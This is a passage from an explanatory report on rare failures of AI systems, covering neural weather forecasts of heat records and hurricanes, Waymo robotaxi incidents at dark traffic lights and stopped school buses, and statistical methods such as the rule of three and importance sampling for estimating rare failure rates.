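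They therefore compared ensembles with ensembles, using land temperatures in 2022 and records relative to 1979–2017. They also included a version of the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction, because most weather services correct the raw output before using it.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score on heat records, 3 days ahead | Actual records per forecast record, 3 days ahead | Records above every member, across lead times |
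|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| FGN | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

The raw physics-based ensemble missed about four in ten records completely. After correction, the ensemble missed about as many records as the neural models did, but it predicted too many records overall. The neural models predicted close to the right number, and weather station observations confirmed the overall result.

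This is good evidence that neural models can predict heat beyond a local record, and it contradicts the expectation that probabilistic models would share the weakness of earlier models. *Beyond the record* also disputes the claim that neural models generally fail beyond historical extremes. But Wessel and colleagues tested only heat in one year, so their result doesn't show whether the same is true of cold, wind or cyclones. Some of the networks' more recent training data may also have contained similar heat.

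### Tracks in the 2025 and 2026 seasons

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) first used neural models in its live operations in 2025. Its forecasters predict a storm's track (the path of its centre) and its intensity (the maximum sustained wind). After each season, the NHC scores its own forecasts and those of the models on every storm, including weak ones, which avoids the forecaster's dilemma.

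The 2025 Atlantic season had 13 named storms, three of which reached Category 5. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that the official track forecasts did better than nearly all the models, but the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble was slightly better from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the ensemble average did particularly well from 48 to 120 hours ahead. The Atlantic comparison leaves out the first two storms because the DeepMind forecasts were not yet available.

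Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, was one of the three Category 5 storms. According to slides from NOAA, the centre's parent agency, DeepMind's track forecasts for Melissa were as good as the official ones or slightly better, and much better than those of the other individual models.

Some press comparisons make the advantage look larger. TechSpot reported preliminary figures by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami that put the five-day track error at 165 nautical miles for DeepMind and 360 for the main US global model, the GFS. But the GFS was among the least accurate track models that year, and the official forecasts had an error of 162 nautical miles over a slightly different set of forecasts.

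Cyclones can also have unusual tracks. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

### Intensity is harder

A good track forecast says little about intensity. ECMWF's own neural model had lower track errors than the official forecasts in 2025, but its intensity forecasts showed practically no skill, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Skill here means improvement over a simple baseline that uses past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour:

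skill = 100% · (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

Part of the problem is the training data. ERA5's grid is too coarse to represent the narrow ring of strongest wind around a cyclone's centre, so its cyclones are weaker than the real ones. A network can therefore reproduce ERA5 perfectly and still underestimate every strong hurricane.

Probabilistic training alone doesn't stop weather models from underestimating cyclone intensity. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared ensemble forecasts of cyclones from 2025. FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored. But both FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed closer to the reference.

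The DeepMind system that the hurricane centre used adds better cyclone data to its training. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, trained an FGN model jointly on global weather and expert records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, which include maximum winds. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its average track error five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. Its intensity error three days ahead was 3.75 knots (about 2 m/s) lower than that of HAFS, a high-resolution US hurricane model.

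It also did better on rapid intensification, an increase in wind speed of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. Its score, the number of correct warnings divided by the sum of correct warnings, false alarms and misses, was 0.5, compared with just under 0.3 for the leading operational models. A score of 0.5 still means one false alarm or miss for every correct warning.

Most of these researchers work for Google, and Cangialosi and Martinez are also among the authors. Live seasons provide a useful check because nobody could tune the model to storms that had not happened yet. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reported preliminary figures in which DeepMind's model ranked first for both track and intensity in the Atlantic and the Pacific. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that, in 2026 up to 6 September,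 the model had kept pace with the official intensity forecasts, while a weighted combination of several models did best.

These successes don't contradict the removal experiment. DeepMind's model was trained on decades of observed cyclones, including very strong ones, whereas Sun and colleagues had removed the strong ones from their training data. The live seasons show that a network can forecast rare, violent storms when it has been trained on good records of similar ones, but not how it would handle a storm much stronger than any in those records.

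### Preparing for a storm without precedent

Giving rare examples more weight, as in the training methods for weak X-ray subgroups, can't help when the training data contains none. Sun and colleagues suggest simulating stronger cyclones with physics-based models and adding the simulations to the training data. It is hard to place an artificial storm in a realistic global atmosphere without teaching the network something false.

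Weather services can also keep running physics-based models alongside neural ones, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. Alet and colleagues found that adding their model to the hurricane centre's usual combination of intensity models reduced the error by about 6% on average, and at long lead times that combination was better than their model alone. The two kinds of model tend to make different errors, so a large disagreement between them can alert a forecaster that one of them may be wrong about a storm.

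## Robotaxis at dark traffic lights and stopped school buses

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The taxis have no driver on board to take over, so when the software is uncertain, it has to decide alone or ask a person elsewhere. In late 2025 the taxis had trouble with traffic lights that had lost power and with school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Both situations are unusual but plainly part of city driving. The public documents describe the driving system as a whole and don't separate its neural networks from the rest of the software.

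### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had planned for dark signals. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, where all drivers stop and then take turns. In some cases a car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. The assistant gives information or advice but does not drive the car.

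Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first lights failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable problems. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

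Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of these the car eventually drove on by itself. In at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve the car, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). The 1,593 figure includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so dividing it by the 7,000 signals does not give a failure rate.

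The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the police, fire and emergency departments. The agency counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. In seven incidents, stalled cars blocked public transport. The city considers these figures too low because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

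The city's records don't entirely fit Waymo's timeline. Firefighters on their way to the burning substation at about 2:20 pm found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it, and dispatchers began calling the company's emergency hotline at about 3 pm. The surge at 5 pm can't explain either event. Nobody has published why that first car stopped, and the cause may have been unrelated to a dark signal.

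### When every car asks for help at once

A power cut can overload a team of assistants that copes easily on other days. In an invented example, a company has 500 cars, and each request takes an assistant two minutes.

| | Ordinary day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per car | One every ten hours | One every ten minutes |
| Requests per hour from all cars | 50 | 3,000 |
| Work per hour | 100 minutes | 6,000 minutes |
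| Assistants needed on average | 1.7 | 100 |

On an ordinary day, the cars run into difficulties independently of one another. If their requests for help arrive at random, more than six will be open at once only about 0.2% of the time, so ten assistants seem more than enough.

During the power cut, those ten assistants can answer five requests a minute, so giving each of the 500 cars one answer takes 100 minutes. Once the queue has built up, a car waits about 90 minutes, gets two minutes of help and drives for eight minutes before it has to ask again. At any moment, about 450 cars are waiting. Each car's software behaves as it would on any other day, so the company could test a single car at dark signals thousands of times without discovering the problem.

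Outsiders can't repeat this calculation with Waymo's own figures. Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, The Voice of San Francisco reported. But SFCTA notes that Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars. Waymo's accounts of the day also omit the number of requests and the waiting times.

The power cut also made it harder for assistants to help the robotaxis. A Waymo spokesperson said that damage to local connectivity had delayed some confirmations, according to a San Francisco Standard article reposted by Lightsource. Some robotaxis blocked others. A comment published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the assistants handle each car separately.

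The emergency hotline, another human fallback, was overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed the hotline. The city reports an earlier case in June 2025, when its dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response.

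Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That fits most of the evidence, although the software is designed to make a car wait in the road until somebody answers.

### Fewer questions from the cars

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and says they worked well in smaller power cuts. The company can now mark a whole region as blacked out. According to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, a Waymo manager said at the hearing that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark lights. Waymo has also set up an alert to warn staff of sudden increases in requests about dark lights.

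In the invented example, reducing requests to one per car every two hours would keep about eight assistants busy on average, so a team of ten could just cope. But the cars would then have to handle more intersections without requesting confirmation. Their 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they can, though Waymo hasn't said how many included a confirmation.

The change also addresses only one cause of simultaneous requests. An earthquake could block roads, damage the mobile network and raise questions unrelated to traffic lights. San Francisco has therefore asked the state to require robotaxi companies to have emergency plans, with stricter requirements for larger fleets, and to test them in joint exercises with local agencies.

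### Driving past stopped school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off. In Texas, drivers who approach such a bus must stop and stay stopped. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, so the situation is known to its engineers and common for the fleet. The difficulty is in the variants, such as a bus stopped on the far side of a wide road or at the end of a side street.

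The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report about one car. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes how the car approached the right side of a bus from a side street, crossed in front of it near children getting off, and turned left around it past the stop arm.

Waymo traced one group of violations to a software release of 20 August 2025. The company's explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and comes down to four steps:

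1. A car slowed or stopped for a school bus.
2. Another feature of the software, which keeps the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, checked whether the car was in the way.
3. The August release had changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, and as a result this feature sometimes wrongly concluded that the car was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle.
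4. The car drove on to get out of the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The feature existed before August without causing this behaviour, and not obstructing a bus is a sensible rule. It conflicted with the requirement to stay stopped only after the engineers changed a different part of the system. The new software gives priority to staying stopped.

Waymo installed the fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December. The cars did not need to go to a garage, and Waymo had no other owners to notify because it owned them all. The recall was mainly a public record of a defect that Waymo had already fixed. The company linked the fault to 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

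The August release can't explain every violation. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, so the problem there seems to have begun before August.

### Violations after the fix

The cars kept passing stopped buses after the update. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports 24 violations in Austin since the start of the school year, the latest on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

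The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't enforce rules, published details of the January case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In clear daylight, an empty Waymo approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Four other vehicles drove past the bus in the meantime. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo passed the bus while both stop arms were still out. Another vehicle followed it. There was no crash.

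In this case the fallback was available but gave the wrong answer, so a larger team would not necessarily have prevented the mistake. The preliminary report doesn't explain what the assistant could see or why they answered no. The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause of the Austin incidents, and CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January 2026 that their work could take 12 to 14 months.

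In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to the Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

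The fix may still have lowered the rate of incidents, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, whereas the regulator may have counted later incidents over a much longer period. As an invented example, if there had been ten incidents in the two months before the fix and fifteen in the ten months after it, 60% would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to 1.5. A real comparison requires the number of stopped buses the cars encountered in each period, which the regulator has asked Waymo to provide.

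Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if a bus camera or a witness records it.

### Perception, decision and fallback

A robotaxi can fail by misreading a scene, by reading it correctly but choosing the wrong action, or by asking for help and getting none that is useful. The evidence suggests that the type of failure varied from case to case.

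| Case | Perception | Decision | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | Waymo says the cars recognised most dead signals, but has published no detailed data | Cars followed a rule to wait for an answer | Failed, because answers came too late |
| School buses, September to November 2025 | Cars had usually noticed the bus, since they slowed or stopped for it | Failed, because they moved off to avoid obstructing it | The recall report mentions no role for it |
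| Austin, 12 January 2026 | Uncertain, because the car had to ask whether the signals were active | The car stopped correctly, then followed the answer | Failed, because the answer was wrong |
| Other violations after the fix | Cause not published | Cause not published | Cause not published |

Perception errors may also have contributed to other school bus cases. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met the Austin school district in December 2025 to discuss collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". That suggests the engineers wanted the cars to recognize the signals better, but no investigator has found that poor recognition caused the violations.

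The distinction affects the remedy. More pictures of school buses in the training data might have allowed the car in the January case to recognise the signals without requesting help. They would not have corrected the priority rule that failed in the autumn or affected the queue of requests during the power cut.

### Recalls for floods and roadworks

Waymo recalled its software for two more uncommon road conditions in 2026. In the May recall, a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop when it detected a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Since the car had detected the water, the fault seems to lie in its decision to keep driving. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026). Waymo had no permanent solution when it announced the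 recall, so it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps.

The June recall concerned cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways and drive through them at speed. Waymo reported to NHTSA that the software may have either put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the zone. The company restricted freeway driving while it worked on new software.

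Both temporary measures narrowed the intended domain until the cars could handle all of it. Austin's school district had similarly asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children travel by bus, but CBS News reports that the company refused.

A software recall can repair an entire fleet within days, but a faulty update can spread just as widely. A routine release introduced the school bus fault by changing a part of the system that predicts how other road users will behave. A maker therefore has to retest rare situations with every release, including those that earlier versions handled correctly.

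### What Waymo's safety record can show

Waymo says its cars have 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. It also claims 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). When NHTSA opened the school bus investigation, it noted that the cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week.

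If the comparison with human drivers is sound, these figures are a strong argument that the cars are safer on average. But the figures count only crashes, so they don't include the recorded school bus violations, none of which caused a crash, or the delay when an ambulance arrives 40 minutes late. They also average over all driving, most of which involves no flood, power cut or stopped bus. Even 100 million miles may contain too few of some rare situations to prove that the cars rarely fail in them.

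Comparisons limited to school bus violations are more relevant, but the published ones are unfair in both directions. Waymo has pointed out that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 such violations a year, compared with about two dozen by its own cars, but there are far more human drivers. A school district official replied that about 98% of the people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, whereas Waymo kept receiving them. However, a fleet of taxis encounters many more school buses than one person does. A fair comparison would count violations per encounter with a stopped bus, for Waymo's cars and for human drivers on the same roads.

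Waymo has made a more specific comparison for a collision in January 2026, when a child ran into the street from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The scene resembles the Fraunhofer catalogue's example of a ball rolling out from behind a parked car. Blad reports that the car hit the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo says the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and estimates from a model that an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This comparison is more informative about a rare event than a crash average, although the estimate is the company's own. It doesn't address whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph outside a school with children and a crossing guard nearby. NHTSA is investigating how the car was meant to behave near schools, including its speed.

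## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test set

Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, so a situation that arises once in ten million miles would have come up about ten times. Even if the cars had handled all ten correctly, their true failure rate in that situation could be as high as one in four. A manufacturer testing before release usually has far fewer examples.

### The rule of three

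Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. It then passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For ten tests, the exact bound is 26% and the rule of three gives 30%, but the difference is negligible for a few hundred tests.

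The makers of the dictation program would therefore need about 30,000 tests without a failure to support a claim that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of failure-free tests needed for weaker claims: 29 for a rate below 10%, 299 for below 1% and 2,995 for below 0.1%.

This bound means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. People can easily mistake it for an estimate of the failure rate, but a flawless system would get the same bound. It also doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound.

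Many published tests are too small for the claims people base on them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines collections of prompts that test whether a language model produces harmful text. One collection has 313 prompts, and a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass all of them 73% of the time. The same model would pass all 2,100 prompts in the largest collection reviewed 12% of the time.

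A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. If the dictation program fails once in its 30,000 tests, its makers need about 47,000 tests in total to support the same claim. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing learned control programs, shows that the required number of tests grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. It suggests enlarging a test only while success still looks feasible. This saves effort, but a team that checks the ordinary bound after every batch and stops at the first favourable result will certify a bad system more than 5% of the time, so it needs a bound that holds whenever it stops.

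### How many miles a car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to safety*. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. The researchers imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
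|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies during the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The death rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 5 billion | 225 years |
| The death rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |

The 5-billion-mile figure applies only if the cars really are 20% safer, and even then the test has only a 50% chance of showing it. Measuring the rate to within 20% takes so long because it requires about 96 deaths, and safer cars have to drive further before that many occur.

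Less severe events are much easier to test. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule of three requires about 3.9 million miles without an injury, which the same fleet would cover in about two months.

Fleets have grown since 2016, and at the two million miles a week that Waymo's cars were adding in 2025, 275 million miles would take a little over two and a half years. But those cars already carry passengers, so the evidence comes after release, and their software changes along the way. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a short reply on a system-safety mailing list, Thomas (2016) adds that the test miles must cover the same range and frequency of conditions as the human miles, so a hundred million miles in dry, sunny suburbs would not support a claim about all American roads.

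Aviation has stricter targets. According to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020), the most critical aircraft functions are allowed to fail about once in a billion hours. Confirming that rate by direct testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. By comparison, the best image classifiers of 2020 made more than one error per hundred images.

### Testing rare slices more heavily

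Developers who know which situations cause trouble can use fewer tests than random sampling would require. They can test many examples of each situation and then weight the results by how often it occurs in use, as in the formula for slice errors.

In the following invented example, the makers of the dictation program have 10,000 tests and count a failure whenever the program invents a sentence.

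| Slice | Share of recordings in use | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 recordings in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dictation | 98.9% | 6,000 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Long pause in a quiet room | 1% | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Long pause beside a street | 0.1% | 2,000 | 60 | 3% | 3 |

The estimated total is 8 failures per 100,000 recordings, or 1 in 12,500. A random sample of 10,000 recordings would contain 0.8 failures on average, and about 45% of such samples would contain none. The heavier testing also gives the developers 70 failures to study.

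But the estimate is accurate only if the shares in the second column are. Suppose the developers got the 0.1% share for street recordings from a quiet town, and the share across all hospitals is 0.5%. Street recordings then cause 15 failures per 100,000 recordings instead of 3, and the total rises from 8 to 20. Testing another 100,000 street recordings would measure their 3% failure rate more precisely but wouldn't correct the error in their share.

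Counting how often a situation occurs takes less work than testing it. Measuring its share of recordings to within 20% takes about 96 occurrences, by the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for deaths. If the situation occurs in one recording out of 1,000, that means going through about 96,000 recordings. A program that measures pauses and background noise can do the counting, so nobody has to transcribe the recordings.

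The first row of the table is a bigger problem. By the rule of three, a program that handles 6,000 ordinary recordings without a failure could still have a failure rate on them as high as 1 in 2,000, or about 50 per 100,000, which is several times the estimate for the other two slices combined. Heavy testing of rare slices measures the failures that developers expect, but it can't replace many ordinary tests unless there is another reason to believe that the program handles ordinary recordings safely.

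### Importance sampling

Driving doesn't divide neatly into slices, because a dangerous moment depends on the positions and speeds of several vehicles over several seconds. Importance sampling extends the same idea to such cases. The tester draws dangerous cases more often than they occur in reality and corrects for it afterwards:

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) · Σ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the test cases, p is how often each case occurs in real use, and q is how often the tester draws it. F(xᵢ) is 1 if the system fails on case xᵢ and 0 otherwise. The fraction p/q is called the likelihood ratio.

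Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and a tester makes it happen on half of all simulated trips. Each trip with a cut-in then has a likelihood ratio of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 1,000 simulated trips produce 25 crashes, all after a car cuts in, the estimated crash rate is 25 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 200,000. A tester who sampled trips at random would need about 600,000 of them without a crash to show that the rate is no higher than that.

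The estimate is correct on average only if q is above zero for every case that can occur and cause a failure. In practice, q also has to be large enough in those cases. Suppose the car also crashes whenever a lorry sheds its load, which happens on one trip in 100,000, but the tester's simulation includes this on only one trip in a million. A run of 1,000 trips will almost certainly contain no such lorry. The tester will then report a crash rate of 1 in 200,000, which will look precise even though the true rate is three times as high. If a lorry does appear, its likelihood ratio of 10 raises the estimate to about 1%.

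### A driving test with dangerous traffic

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun et al., Nature, 2023) uses a neural network to choose the dangerous cases. In the simulation, the surrounding vehicles normally move like vehicles in recorded traffic. At certain moments, the network makes one of them do something dangerous, with a probability it learned in training. The likelihood ratio for a whole trip is the product of the ratios at each step.

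Training such a network is difficult because very few events in traffic lead to a crash. The researchers therefore removed the uneventful moments from the training data, which eliminated 99.3% of all time steps in a preliminary experiment.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the car under test crashed about once in 6.3 million trips of 400 metres in ordinary traffic, and once in about 310 trips in the dangerous traffic. Estimating the ordinary crash rate to within about 30% would take 190 million ordinary trips but only 91,000 dangerous ones, about 2,100 times fewer. As a check, Feng and colleagues simulated 234 million ordinary trips. For each type of crash, the corrected rates from the dangerous traffic agreed with the rates from ordinary traffic, within the precision of the estimates.

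They then drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer simulated the traffic around it. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. The researchers say ordinary traffic would require 25 million and 21 million tests, a speed-up of more than 100,000 times. Those two totals must have been calculated, since nobody drove that many tests. For simulated 25-kilometre trips, on which crashes are less rare, the speed-up was about 940 times.

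One version of the method underestimated the crash rate because its network learned from traffic that the network itself was generating. The researchers noticed the error by comparing the estimate with results from ordinary traffic. A tester who uses the method to avoid ordinary tests wouldn't have those results.

Feng and colleagues' estimates are unbiased only in the sense that they match the ordinary simulation on average. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones, the likelihood ratios and the estimated crash rate are wrong. The simulation mainly varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles. The researchers list weather and temporary changes to the road among the conditions that future versions could add, so a car that does very well in this test may still handle a flooded lane badly.

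### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

Failures also become more likely as people use a system more. If each of 100,000 inputs has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, estimated how the largest risk grows with the number of inputs in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They tested Anthropic's own language models.

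A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that causes no failure on one attempt may still have a small probability of causing one. Jones and colleagues measured this probability for each query in a small set. They wanted to forecast how likely the most dangerous query in a much larger set was to cause a failure.

They first convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries. They then use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail takes one of three standard shapes, and the researchers assume one of them, the Gumbel shape. The share S of queries that score above ψ then follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

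log S(ψ) = a·ψ + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate, for example, the score that one query in 100,000 exceeds. The method works even when no query in the small set has produced a failure, as long as the probabilities are measurable.

In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 queries has a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by 0.8, from −5 to −4. Under the Gumbel assumption, each further tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.8 again.

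| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −5 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −3.2 | 0.06% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −2.56 | 0.28% |

The forecast is sensitive to the few highest values. If the riskiest of the 1,000 queries had an exponent of −4.2 instead of −4, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.11% instead of 0.28%.

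### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

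The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same set of forecasts as the 72% figure, the errors in the other 28% must average at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. The forecasts are therefore usually informative but sometimes very wrong, and a developer can't tell which from the forecast alone.

Another experiment is closer to ordinary use. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions that turned a model into an assistant for fields such as sales or medicine. They then forecast how likely the model would be to choose an undesirable answer to a multiple-choice question under the worst instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, against 12 for the simpler method. Developers most need a forecast for questions on which no instructions in the small set pushed that probability above 50%, and there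 the error was 14 points, against 18 for the simpler method.

The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones and that the risk keeps growing in the same way beyond the test data. If a different kind of fault appears only once in 50,000 queries, the ten riskiest of 1,000 test queries will probably not include it.

Developers could try the same approach on speech recognisers by measuring the probability that Whisper outputs text for each silent pause. The highest values among 1,000 pauses might then give a rough forecast for 100,000 pauses.

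### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Jones and colleagues look for the riskiest input. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) instead asked how often a model produces a particular word or word fragment when its inputs come from a precisely defined random source. They used very small language models and inputs such as random strings of English words.

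With such small models, Wu and Hilton could find nearly exact answers by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. They picked outputs that occurred between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. They searched for inputs that make the chosen output more likely and corrected the results by the likelihood ratio. Another method recorded the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, split each set into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part as if they were independent. From 65,536 recordings, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The method then counted how many combinations would produce the output, so it didn't need to find any input that produces it.

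Importance sampling was more accurate, and all these methods beat random sampling. But importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code derived from its input. Finding an input with a given code is practically impossible, but the probability of each code is easy to calculate because the codes behave like random numbers.

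Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same data. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no examples and estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. The method that recombines activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts aren't necessarily independent.

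Parulekar and Liu's own method splits one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If one case in ten reaches the first level of danger, and one in ten of those reaches the next, and so on, an event at the sixth level has a probability of one in a million. At each level, the method keeps the cases that got furthest and produces variations of them. Its estimates were closer to the truth overall but more scattered. The ranking of the methods depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. For a safety check, a method that tends to overestimate the probability of failure may be preferable.

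Newer work applies these ideas to longer texts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), importance sampling with 1,000 samples per query agreed with random sampling with 10,000 for most queries. This tenfold reduction is useful but much smaller than the speed-ups in the driving experiment. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model but devotes more of the budget to unfinished texts that seem to be heading towards the rare event.

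### Situations nobody has listed

None of these methods can estimate how often a particular situation occurs if nobody has thought of it. The table omits any slice that nobody has named, and an event missing from a simulator has zero probability in it, no matter how often the simulator samples dangerous cases.

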